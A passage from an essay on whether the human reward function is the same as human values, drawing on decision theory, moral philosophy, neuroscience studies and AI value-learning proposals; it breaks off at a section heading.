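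Some people change one of their answers when they see this inconsistency, which suggests they had made a mistake, but others keep both answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a study of the Allais choices in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who wants to be consistent could switch either from A to B or from D to C, and the axioms don't favour either change.

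She might also defend both choices. If she chose B and drew ticket 1, knowing that she had given up a certain million would be worse than winning nothing in a gamble she would probably have lost anyway. We can represent this by treating "nothing after giving up a certain million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility. If \$1 million has a utility of 1, \$5 million has 1.2 and the regretful outcome has −2, then A has a higher expected utility than B (1 against 0.99), and D has a higher one than C (0.12 against 0.11). This seems a fair description of how some people feel. But it makes the theory fit by changing the list of outcomes after seeing the choices, and the same method could make the theory fit any choices at all.

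### Goods that people can't compare

Completeness fails for a different reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may not think either option is better, or that they are equally good. If she thought they were equally good, an extra £100 for moving would make her prefer to move, and it obviously wouldn't. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experimental evidence that people have such gaps.

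The construction requires an exact figure, which hides gaps in a person's preferences. The woman in the stimulation example might be sure that she would take the gamble for a 40 per cent chance of ordinary life and refuse it for a 5 per cent chance, but have no answer in between. If the interviewer insists on a number, she may say 20 per cent, though she might as easily have said 10 or 30. It would be more accurate to say that stimulation has a utility between 0.05 and 0.4 for her.

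Some decision theorists argue that a rational person must have complete preferences, because gaps allow other people to exploit her. Suppose our migrant has a place in the democracy with a £100 grant. She has no preference between this and a place in the secure country, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between the secure country and the democracy without the grant, so she agrees to swap back and ends up where she started, but without the £100.

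*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* relies on a reply by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. Someone who hasn't decided which of two countries is better can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule she refuses the second swap without having to decide between the countries. This seems to answer the argument from exploitation, but it makes what she should choose now depend on what she turned down earlier, which some decision theorists regard as irrational in itself.

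### Any behaviour fits some utility function

No behaviour can violate the axioms if a theorist may describe outcomes however she likes. For example, a man who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might start with an apple, pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, pay another to swap the cherry for a banana, and pay a third to get his apple back. No utility function over fruit can explain this, but a function over whole histories can, if it assigns 1 to this exact series of swaps and 0 to every other history.

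The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point about behaviour in general. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the resulting history above all others. AI Impacts' reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function could return 1 for whatever it actually does.

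We can find a utility function over whole histories that fits anything a person does, so finding one doesn't show what the person values. If a man drops a plate, some utility function gives its highest score to the history in which he drops it, but that doesn't mean he wanted a broken plate. To learn anything useful, we have to limit the outcomes to things he might plausibly care about, such as fruit, money and unbroken plates. This is sensible, but we have to choose the limits using what we already believe about people's values, because we can't infer them from his behaviour alone.

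We have seen the man drop one plate. Even if we also knew what he would do in other situations, such as when someone offered him a tray, we couldn't tell from his behavior alone that he was trying not to drop it. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by imagining an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and asking whether the observer can work out what the person wants.

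"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function $R$, which here means whatever the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it. Suppose a man always orders tea instead of coffee. He may prefer tea and be good at getting what he wants. He may prefer coffee and always do the opposite of what would satisfy him. Or he may not care what he drinks and order tea by reflex. All three explanations predict the same order in any café he could visit, so watching him order more drinks would not show which one is right.

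Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence equally well. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The explanation that the man wants nothing needs only a list of what he does, so it is about as short as any explanation could be. The explanation that he is perfectly perverse is about as short as the one that he is sensible, because it only puts a minus sign in front of both his wants and his planner. They also argue that a realistic account would be much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify exactly how strong each of his biases is.

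Asking the man what he wants doesn't fully solve the problem, because his answer is also behaviour. A perverse planner would make him say "tea" when he wanted coffee. To believe him, we have to assume that people usually speak sincerely and know something about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they are partly about what counts as a reasonable way to pursue a goal. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

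So the result means that a utility function built from someone's choices includes assumptions that didn't come from those choices. It doesn't rule out knowing what other people want. For example, someone who chose the longer trial in the cold-water experiment might have wanted less pain and remembered it badly, or might have remembered it perfectly and wanted more. We accept the first explanation because of the interviews, how quickly people pulled out their hands, and our belief that people dislike pain.

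*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. If they do, the perverse coffee-lover is very unlikely, but we should expect ordinary slips and shortcuts. Choices that people make after long deliberation also count for more under this assumption, which brings the inferred preferences closer to what they would endorse on reflection. The assumption is itself normative, but it is much more plausible than the assumption that people are perverse.

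### The reasons behind a preference

Even if we knew a woman's preferences exactly, we might not know her values. Suppose two women both give ordinary life a utility of 1, stimulation 0.2 and death 0. One refuses stimulation because she wants to bring up her children, and the other because she is terrified of surgery. The second woman may accept a device that works without surgery, and the first may reconsider once her children have grown up.

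We could add these details to the outcomes and ask each woman about "stimulation without surgery" and "stimulation after the children have left home". Their functions would then differ. But we would know to ask these questions only because we already knew the women's reasons, and without them we would have to ask again in every new situation.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes this its main objection to treating preferences as values. It calls "preference" a thin concept because a preference conveys only that one option is better than another. Concepts like honesty, beauty and health are thick because they both describe and evaluate. The paper proposes that people first judge their options by several thick concepts, then weigh those judgements against each other as far as they can, and then decide. The first woman might judge a life of stimulation excellent for pleasure and terrible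 for her children, and then give far more weight to the children. Her preference is the result of applying her values in this way.

Sometimes a preference doesn't exist until the person goes through the process of choosing. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* gives the example of a designer who wants a vase to be light, strong, cheap and beautiful, but can't say how much strength she would give up for beauty until she has held several different vases. If an interviewer asked her beforehand, her answers would be guesses. People know even less about a life of constant stimulation than she knows about her next vase, so the figure of 0.2 may also be a guess.

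The axioms also put very few limits on what a person may want. A smoker who ranks cigarettes above his health can satisfy all four, as can a man who enjoys hurting animals. Their utility functions would represent their preferences exactly, including any they would reject on reflection.

### The function as an ideal

Defenders of the construction can accept many of these criticisms, because they don't have to claim that it describes how people actually choose. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* compares the theorem's assumptions to the frictionless planes of physics textbooks, which don't exist but help physicists understand real surfaces. *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia article, recommends thinking of preferences as a person's judgements about which acts would best promote good outcomes, rather than as her overt choices. Its version of the theory presents the axioms as requirements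 of rationality. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to the psychological evidence that people are irrational, by distinguishing a person's goals from how well she pursues them.

On this view, we should build the function from the preferences a person would have after correcting her mistakes. The people who chose the longer cold-water trial would have to compare the two trials side by side, and those who made the Allais choices would have to look at the table of tickets. The function would then describe something much closer to values in the reflective sense, which makes it a better candidate than a function built from raw choices.

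But the axioms aren't enough to correct a person's preferences. The person with the Allais preferences must change something to satisfy them, but she needs other reasons to decide what. The axioms give the contented smoker no reason to change anything. And if completeness isn't a requirement of rationality, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues, then a perfectly rational migrant might have no utility function that covers both countries. The correction depends mostly on reasons that come from the person's values, such as the smoker's thoughts about his health or the migrant's about freedom.

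Some philosophers also doubt that a function that fits a person's preferences must correspond to her actual desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* discusses this doubt in connection with a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, and replies that if someone's preferences fit a utility function, the best explanation is probably that the function represents what she wants. This reply is reasonable but limited. If the woman consistently prefers a one-in-four chance of ordinary life to certain stimulation, she probably cares about something in ordinary life that stimulation would take away, but we would still have to ask her what it is.

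If a woman ranks ordinary life first, stimulation second and death last, her ranking already satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms give her no reason to change it. She might still put stimulation first after correcting all her mistakes, but she would need some other reason to do so. Her utility function would then rank lives as total reward does, as someone who believes that values are what the reward function rewards might hope.

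## Moral principles that override immediate reward

Suppose two accountants each turn down a bribe, one because she expects the police to find out and the other because she thinks taking bribes is wrong. A utility function built from their choices might be the same for both, but only the second is acting on a principle. A principle is a general rule or commitment that a person follows even when another act is more attractive at the moment. Honest people seem to give up reward for their principles, but this is evidence against the claim that the human reward function is the same as human values only if following the principle lowers their total expected reward. Some of them give up a reward now and get a larger one later, as the claim predicts.

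### Principles that pay

A shopkeeper who never cheats her customers gives up a little money every day, but her reputation keeps people coming back. *From computational ethics to morality* (Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho, 2023) argues that we can understand moral principles in general this way. It models a person as a reinforcement learner and her principles as a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. According to a standard theorem, at least one fixed policy brings the highest possible return if there are finitely many situations and actions and every reward is finite. The paper calls this policy an objective ethic.

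The theorem shows only that each reward function has a best policy, which can differ from one function to another. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho point out that a function covering only the individual's own interests leads to egoism, while one covering everybody's leads to utilitarianism. The identity claim concerns the reward signal in one person's brain, so the egoistic function is the relevant one. For example, a selfish shopkeeper's best policy might be to treat her regular customers honestly and cheat tourists.

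A conscience changes the calculation. Suppose an engineer's business partner has shown him an invention that she hasn't patented yet, and a rival company offers to buy the design from him. Selling it would bring him a reward of 100 now, but guilt would cost him 15 in every period from then on, for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guilt adds up to

$$15 + 0.9 \times 15 + 0.9^2 \times 15 + \dots = \frac{15}{1 - 0.9} = 150$$

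Selling therefore has a return of −50, while refusing has a return of 0. An engineer who cared only about reward would also refuse, so this engineer's refusal is no evidence that he values anything else. The same is true of someone who refuses a ruinous drug.

### The memory pill

Now suppose the company also offers the engineer a pill to take straight after the sale. The pill will erase his memory of the betrayal and make him believe he inherited the money, and nobody else will ever find out. Without the guilt, selling has a return of 100. Even if the pill took one period to work, guilt would reduce the return by only 15, to 85. Someone maximising return would accept the offer, so if the engineer still refuses, he is not maximising return.

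Someone who refuses the offer may even think the pill makes it worse. His partner still loses her invention, and he will never apologise or pay her back, because he won't know he wronged her. If he sees guilt as a sign that he has wronged someone, he has no more reason to want the pill than a driver who is low on fuel has to cover the gauge. The pill would solve the problem only if guilt were all that was wrong with betraying her.

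The case avoids some of the distractions of wireheading because the reward comes from money and the engineer goes on living an ordinary life. He might also refuse for a non-utilitarian reason, that he promised to keep his partner's secret, even if the company's customers would gain more from the invention than she would lose.

### Wanting, wanting to want, and valuing

The engineer may want the money badly and still refuse it, so we need some way to tell his values from his other desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers one by distinguishing desires to do or have something (first-order desires) from desires about one's own desires (second-order desires). For example, a smoker might want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes.

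Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move him to act. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he gives in to the craving, he feels that something other than himself has moved him. The other doesn't care which desire he acts on, and Frankfurt called him a wanton. By this test, the engineer values loyalty if he wants to act on his loyalty rather than his desire for the money, even on a day when he fails to.

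Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires. If a person can be indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins, he can be indifferent to his second-order ones too, and adding a third level wouldn't help. Watson thought Frankfurt had overlooked the difference between desiring something and valuing it, which involves judging it to be good. A mother whose baby is screaming in the bath may have a sudden urge to drown him, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles he would put forward, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life.

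In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that an agent that simply wanted sweets would also want to keep wanting them, because wanting them helps it get them. People, however, often want sweets but wish they didn't, or dislike homework but wish they liked it. Byrnes thinks people have these second-order desires mostly because they want to have the desires that their friends and idols would admire.

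If Byrnes is right, Watson's objection has more force. A teenager whose friends admire smokers may want to want cigarettes, and may practise smoking until he does want them, without thinking smoking is worthwhile. He has a second-order desire to be a smoker, but smoking isn't one of his values. To find out what he values, we would have to ask what he thinks is worth wanting, as well as what he wants to want.

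### Constraints and weights

People also differ in how their principles affect their decisions. A principle can act as a weight, so that breaking it counts as a cost to set against the benefits. Or it can act as a constraint, which rules out some acts before the person compares the rest. Let $R(a)$ be the return from an act $a$, and let $v(a)$ be 1 if the act breaks the principle and 0 if it doesn't. The two kinds of decision are then

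$$\text{weight: choose } a \text{ to maximise } R(a) - c\,v(a) \qquad\qquad \text{constraint: maximise } R(a) \text{ among acts with } v(a) = 0$$

If the engineer's principle has a weight $c$ of 150, he refuses to betray his partner for 100 but agrees for 200. If it is a constraint, he refuses both offers, and it would be misleading to describe the principle as a very large weight.

Hoeft et al. (2025) describe a similar contrast in the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. When no legal norm applies, people may weigh all the reasons for and against an act, much as economists suppose. A legal norm simplifies the decision because people no longer have to weigh those reasons, rather than giving them one more to consider. A promise could work the same way, so that the engineer, having promised to keep his partner's secret, doesn't ask whether today's offer is high enough.

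A constraint can have exceptions. The engineer might refuse to reveal the invention for any amount of money, but reveal it if a hospital needed it to save a child. A single weight on keeping his promise can't easily explain this, because a fortune might bring him more reward than the child's survival would. It makes more sense if his promise rules out some reasons for revealing the invention, such as profit, but not others.

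A reward function could produce the same behavior as a strict constraint. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho assume that rewards are finite, since the brain can't release infinite dopamine. But temptations are finite too. If breaking a promise carried a penalty of 1,000 and no bribe could bring a reward above 900, the engineer would refuse every bribe. We can't tell from his refusals alone whether he is following a constraint or avoiding a large penalty.

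### What happens in the brain

Brain scans may help show whether moral principles act as weights or constraints, because the two might involve different processes. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead, tends to rise with how much a person wants what is on offer. Many researchers think this area combines different considerations into a common value signal. Principles that work as weights should change this signal, while principles that work as constraints might rely more on other areas that deal with rules.

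In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (2009), Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned 37 dieters, classing 19 as self-controllers and 18 as lacking self-control. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and for health, then chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral. The value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. When self-controllers turned down something tasty but unhealthy, their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active and seemed to influence the value signal.

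A resolution can therefore act like a weight, changing how valuable a food seems. But a diet isn't a moral principle, and its benefits go to the dieter. Giving up cake now for better health later may well bring a higher return, so this kind of self-control fits the claim that the human reward function is the same as human values.

In *Moral Transgressions Corrupt Neural Representations of Value*, by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2017), participants chose between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The shocks went either to them or to a stranger, but they always kept the money. Most wanted more money to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. Participants who showed this preference more strongly had weaker responses in the dorsal striatum to profit from hurting the stranger. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked how much blame a harmful choice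 would deserve.

This suggests that a principle can reduce the value of dishonest money itself, not just set a penalty against it. The evidence fits a principle that works as a weight better than one that works as a constraint, since participants were comparing amounts of money and pain. But the results are correlations, so the money's lower value could have caused people to refuse it or resulted from their decision to refuse.

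*The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) looked for principles that people would not sell. In a scanner, 32 people read statements ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", and chose between each statement and its opposite, for a total of 62 pairs. After the scans, they could offer to sell each answer for between \$1 and \$100, or refuse to sell it. Anyone who sold an answer had to sign a document stating the opposite. Berns and colleagues counted an answer as sacred if the participant refused to sell it.

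Participants, including 11 whom the researchers didn't scan, put a price on 59 per cent of their answers on average. Most either asked for \$1 or refused to sell, rather than naming a price in between. This looks more like a division between what is for sale and what isn't than a sliding scale of weights. Six to fourteen months later, the participants gave the same answer on 96 per cent of their sacred values. They said they had chosen 73 per cent of these by thinking about right and wrong, compared with 28 per cent of the answers they had been willing to sell.

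Berns and colleagues found that reading about sacred values was associated with more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, areas that earlier studies had linked to moral judgement and to remembering rules. They had reasoned that if sacred values were simply very large weights, activity should instead be strongest in areas that calculate value. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, still cites the finding as consistent with rule-based thinking.

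The small payments are one reason to be cautious about these results. Each participant's pay from the sale was the average over all the items, sold and unsold, so selling one answer could add at most about \$1.60. Someone who won't deny their faith for \$1.60 might do so for a million dollars. Another reason is that the temporoparietal junction also becomes active when people think about what others believe, so its activity might reflect a participant imagining what her family would say if she signed.

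A later study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, reports brain scans of 30 supporters of an associate of Al Qaeda, taken while they rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others, and they decided faster about the sacred ones (4.7 seconds against 5.5). Sacred values went with less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which had been more active when Hare's dieters resisted tasty food, and in the inferior frontal gyrus, part of the region where Berns and colleagues had found more activity. The tasks were different, but we might not expect this result if sacred values always worked by making people recall rules. People who hold a value firmly may not need to think about it.

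Hare's and Crockett's studies suggest that principles change a common value signal, while Berns's suggests a separate process that uses rules. The brain may well do both. Neither finding would show that the human reward function is the same as human values, because the common signal reflects how much a person wants an option after everything they have learned. If the engineer's loyalty lowers that signal for the rival's offer, he has learned to care about loyalty, but refusing the offer won't necessarily bring him more reward.

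### Rewards from imagining what others think

The brain studies don't settle why a principle motivates someone who expects nothing from following it. Byrnes (2025) offers an explanation that gives defenders of the identity claim a better reply to the pill case than guilt does. In *Social drives 1*, he proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces reward in response to other people's feelings, including what he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire seems happy, and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward depends on how such people feel about us, and is pleasant when they feel good about us and unpleasant when they feel bad.

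Byrnes argues that just thinking about these things can trigger the reward. He compares this to fear of spiders. A person who sees a spider stays afraid even after she closes her eyes, because her brain generalises from seeing a spider to believing that one is nearby. In the same way, a man can feel bad about a friend's distress when the friend is hundreds of miles away.

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes adds that people get a small dose of approval whenever they imagine how they look to someone they admire. He suspects that many do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that it is the source of pride. He uses it to explain why people save up for a car, even when saving is unpleasant and the car is three months away. He thinks the reward starts immediately, because they are proud of saving. If so, many people who seem to resist immediate reward are choosing one immediate reward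 over another.

Sympathy Reward doesn't explain why the engineer would refuse the pill. Byrnes points out that people can escape the discomfort of sympathy by helping the person who is suffering or by looking away, which is often easier. The pill is a perfect way of looking away, so the engineer would take it if he wanted only to avoid feeling bad about his partner.

Approval Reward does better. Suppose that whenever the engineer remembers refusing the offer, he imagines his late father's approval and feels a pride worth 12 per period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 120, which is more than the 100 he could get by selling. Refusing then brings the higher return even when the pill would remove all his guilt. To test this explanation, we can change the pill again so that it also gives him a false memory of having refused:

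| Offer | Return from selling | Return from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No pill, guilt only | 100 − 150 = −50 | 0 |
| Pill removes guilt | 100 | 0 |
| Pill removes guilt, and refusing brings pride | 100 | 120 |
| Pill removes guilt and adds a false memory of refusing | 100 + 120 = 220 | 120 |

With the last pill, the engineer gets both the money and the pride. If he still refuses, neither future pride nor future guilt can explain his refusal. He would still imagine his father's disapproval while deciding, but the discomfort of those few minutes would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the difference.

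Byrnes's theory can still explain the refusal, but this explanation supports only the origin claim. After years of imagining approval and disapproval, the engineer has come to see betraying a partner as bad, so he turns down the offer much as other people turn down an addictive drug.

Byrnes also compares breaking a norm in secret to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately calm the person, just as breaking a norm doesn't immediately become comfortable when he knows that nobody will find out. The engineer's refusal may be more than a nervous reaction of this kind, which he might disown on reflection. Someone who is afraid of the box usually agrees that he is in no danger, but the engineer may calmly believe that his partner is in danger.

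### Do people keep rules when nobody is watching?

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 people that help test how much imagined approval matters. In the basic version, each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for the green light, but also made clear that people would earn more by moving as fast as possible. Participants were alone and anonymous, and jumping the light hurt nobody.

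Obeying the rule cost people about half of their possible earnings, but 70 per cent obeyed it. The figure was 58 per cent among those who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked. So at least some, but not most, of the obedience came from inattention.

The researchers then asked other participants what they would do if different proportions of people disapproved of jumping the light. When at most a fifth disapproved, 35 per cent said they would wait, compared with 56 per cent when more than four-fifths disapproved. People who were prone to shame were also more likely to obey. We would expect roughly this if people respond to imagined disapproval, even from strangers who will never know what they did.

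But 19 per cent said they would wait no matter how many people disapproved, and Gächter and colleagues take this as a sign that they respect rules for their own sake. Byrnes could reply that these participants were thinking of their parents or friends, not of strangers on the internet. He makes a similar point about rebels, who may reject the norms around them because they admire a historical figure or a character in a film. This is often true, but if approval from any imagined person counts, it is hard to find a case the theory couldn't explain.

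His account is also speculative, because nobody has found the groups of neurons that he thinks determine whether a person counts as a friend or an enemy. Even if he is right, there is a problem with the claim that the reward function is the same as human values. He thinks that the desires people regard as truly their own come mostly from Approval Reward, while the rest of the reward function mostly produces urges. Suppose a woman's reward function assigns a third slice of cake 6 for the taste and −2 for what she imagines her friends would think. The total of 4 favours eating the cake, but her values are against it, so they would match at most one part of her reward function.

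They might not match even that part. Byrnes describes how a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will come to regard whichever one their friends admire as a real interest and the other as a weakness. This fits Pope's point that people with the same reward circuitry can end up with different values.

Someone who finds approval rewarding may still be aiming at something else. Batson, writing for the National Humanities Center, quotes La Rochefoucauld's remark that the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain from which we hope to gain. Batson replies by distinguishing a person's ultimate goal from the benefits that come with achieving it. Byrnes makes a similar point about bringing a friend good news. He thinks the friend's happiness is what seems good to the person bringing it, and being better liked is incidental. Likewise, the engineer may feel proud of protecting his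 partner, but he could hardly feel that way if he thought he was doing it only to feel proud.

### When principles compete

A person may also have to choose between two principles. In *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?*, Pope considers someone who learned as a child not to steal and later comes across utilitarianism. The rule against stealing forbids robbing a bank, but utilitarianism would allow it if the money made enough people happier. Pope suggests that values are brain circuits that tend to preserve themselves. If so, the rule against stealing can influence whether the person accepts utilitarianism, and in what form, because the person learned the rule first.

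Pope describes three ways this could end. The person might reject utilitarianism altogether, but then she would have less guidance on questions that her old rule against stealing doesn't cover, such as which charity to support. She might use utilitarianism to choose charities but still refuse to steal. Or she might adopt a version of utilitarianism that tells people to follow generally beneficial rules, including the one against stealing. Pope compares the last two to negotiated settlements.

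This resembles how people deal with moral theories, though we don't need bargaining circuits to explain it. The philosopher John Rawls described a similar process, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In both accounts, the person tests the new principle against what she already believes is right. If she wanted only reward, she would ask which theory would make her happier or more popular.

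Pope's account raises a problem for the idea that reflection reveals a person's values. If earlier principles have an advantage, someone who learned utilitarianism first might rob the bank. The order in which people learn principles doesn't seem like a good reason to prefer one to another. Someone who discovers that the order has influenced her can at least ask whether she would still accept the rule against stealing if she had learned it last. She probably would if she can explain what stealing does to its victims.

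### Goals that outgrow their origins

In the same discussion, Lukas Gloor describes how people come to serve a goal at the expense of the needs that led them to adopt it. He thinks people have deep needs, such as the need for company, and that much of the mind consists of strategies for meeting them. In his view, life goals start out as such strategies, but someone with a life goal cares enough about the objective to judge her success at it separately from her reasons for adopting it.

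For example, a lonely student might join a campaign to clear landmines because she likes the other members. Twenty years later she runs it, and a larger organisation offers to take it over. The takeover would let them clear twice as many mines, but she would lose her job, most of her friends and all the credit. She would oppose it if she still mainly wanted company and esteem, but if clearing mines has become her life goal, she would support it and count it as a success even though her own needs would go unmet.

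Gloor doesn't think people choose a life goal by predicting which one will make them happiest. He compares the choice to one between a weekend at home and a skiing trip. A man may already know he would be more comfortable at home and still have to decide whether comfort matters more to him than an active life. According to Gloor, the man knows he has made the right decision when it feels like his own and not like giving in to pressure or weakness. A defender of the identity claim could call that feeling a reward, but it concerns the decision the man is making now, and he may feel it while expecting a cold and tiring weekend.

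Gloor agrees that reward matters at first. If adopting the goal had immediately made the student miserable, she would probably have dropped it. But this doesn't mean she still values clearing mines for the sake of company.

Some evidence suggests that concern for a person can outlast the rewards that produced it. USC Dornsife describes a study in which people came to care more about someone after that person's happiness was linked to rewards for themselves, and kept caring after the rewards stopped. We can't learn from an experiment whether such feelings would last for decades. Byrnes thinks the brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward, so on his account the campaigner's goal would need continuing support, perhaps from pride.

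What a person values depends on what she would count as success, whether or not reward supports it. A boy may learn that 7 × 8 = 56 to earn gold stars, but the fact isn't about gold stars, and he can keep caring about getting it right when nobody hands them out. The comparison with arithmetic is limited, because a community can reward cruel principles for centuries, while a teacher who rewarded the answer 54 would soon run into trouble. People may therefore have reason to doubt that a principle is right if they learned it through reward, but not to doubt that they hold it.

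### Rationalised and imposed principles

People sometimes call something a principle when it is only an excuse. Gloor notes that the ability to see a decision in a new light helps people resist temptation but also rationalise. Suppose a man says he never gives money to beggars because they might spend it on drink. If he also refuses to buy them a sandwich, concern about drink isn't what stops him, and he may just want to keep his money.

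His principle could still be one of his values if he would endorse it on reflection. If he is ashamed when someone points out the sandwich, and starts buying food for people, then he did care about their welfare but had been failing to act on it. If he looks for another excuse instead, we have less reason to believe him. The same test applies to the engineer. If he talks about loyalty when the rival offers 100 but about the importance of free competition when it offers 200, he probably values loyalty less than he thought.

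Other principles come from a person's society. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) suggest that societies adopt rules without exceptions, even though judging each case separately could sometimes give better results, because such rules help people deal with uncertainty about why others haven't cooperated. If a village requires every household to help repair a flood wall, for instance, nobody has to work out whether a neighbour's bad back is genuine.

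A villager might turn up only because he fears a fine, in which case we learn nothing about his values except that he wants to keep his money. Gächter and colleagues found a similar effect when they added penalties to their traffic-light task. When jumping the light carried a 10 per cent chance of losing all their earnings, 62 per cent of people waited. When the chance was 90 per cent, 78 per cent waited. The additional people were presumably responding to the penalty rather than to a new respect for the rule.

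But another villager might have had the rule imposed on him in the same way and come to agree with it, because he has seen what a flood does to the houses by the river. He would help repair the wall without the threat of a fine, and he would want his children to do the same. He could know exactly how he came to hold the principle and still think it a good one. That would make it one of his values, even if he spends every repair day wishing he were at home.

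## What reward reveals about values and what an AI should aim at

The villager who came to believe in the flood wall may have first turned up only because he feared a fine. Reward and punishment helped give him a value that no longer depends on them. Several researchers have tried to explain what reward contributes in cases like his, mostly because they want to know what an AI should aim at when it serves a person.

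### Values as learned concepts

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, links values to the brain's value function, its learned forecast of reward. Sotala defines values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person now values for their own sake. For example, a child who has enjoyed the company of a cousin, a neighbour and a classmate forms the concept of friendship, and the concept itself comes to feel good. Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as such feelings.

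Some of the support comes from an AI system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented two screens similarly if they were likely to lead to similar scores, even when they looked quite different. People's feelings also spread the way forecasts of reward do. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one. The fear moves back from the snake to the earliest signs that they might encounter one, just as the forecast of a pastry moved back to the shop front.

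Sotala contrasts this definition with a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener, which equates a person's values with their reward function. Sezener's AI would use a person's actions to infer the program that generates their rewards, favouring simple programs. Sotala objects that someone who always maximises a single total of rewards would never be in conflict with themselves. A second difficulty is Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that simplicity can't separate what people want from the biases in how they pursue it.

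If values are defined by learned feelings, they include love of books and friendship, which an inborn reward function leaves out. But they also include the fear of snakes, since it too is a concept loaded with feeling, and most people who have that fear would rather not. Sotala tries to exclude compulsions by counting only what people like, not what they merely crave, but offers this as a preliminary conjecture and admits that the theory doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. The theory also wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. A utilitarian who sends money to help a thousand children described in a report, rather than one child shown in a photograph, seems to hold a value that her feelings don't reflect.

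Seth Herd, who builds computer models of the brain, defends a similar view in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. He thinks that people's values, even abstract ones like freedom, are estimates of discounted future reward. On this view, when a woman says she values freedom, the thought of it triggers dopamine in her brain. Herd argues that this wouldn't let her reward herself all day by thinking about freedom, because brains learn to tell imagining from planning. Someone who daydreams about fresh meat all afternoon is still hungry by evening, so their brain lowers its estimate of the value of daydreaming.

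One commenter replied that heroin would excite their reward circuitry, yet they don't value it, so studying that circuitry alone wouldn't be enough to work out their values. Herd answered that a person who thinks ahead also evaluates the stealing and squalor of an addict's life, and that these outweigh the high. His answer is plausible, but it relies on what the person has learned about addiction, so it supports the view that values are learned forecasts, but not the view that they are the inborn reward function.

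Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, gives reward a smaller role. He thinks people get their concepts of value mainly from language and culture. A child hears words like "fair" and "selfish" in thousands of sentences and learns what they are associated with much as a language model does, by predicting what comes next. Reward then makes some of these concepts feel good and others bad. Inborn rewards strongly influence people when they are cold or hungry, but give them little guidance when they are comfortable, so they then rely on ideas about what one ought to do.

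Millidge also thinks that good and bad feelings spread between ideas that people often hear together, even if the ideas are logically unrelated. If a party that a man likes mentions tariffs in every speech, he may come to like tariffs. Millidge says his account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. If it is broadly right, even the claim about where values come from needs a qualification. Reward may explain why honesty feels good to a woman, but much of what she understands by honesty came from listening to other people. The account also does not distinguish a value she would keep on reflection from a slogan she has merely absorbed.

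### Eating ant larvae

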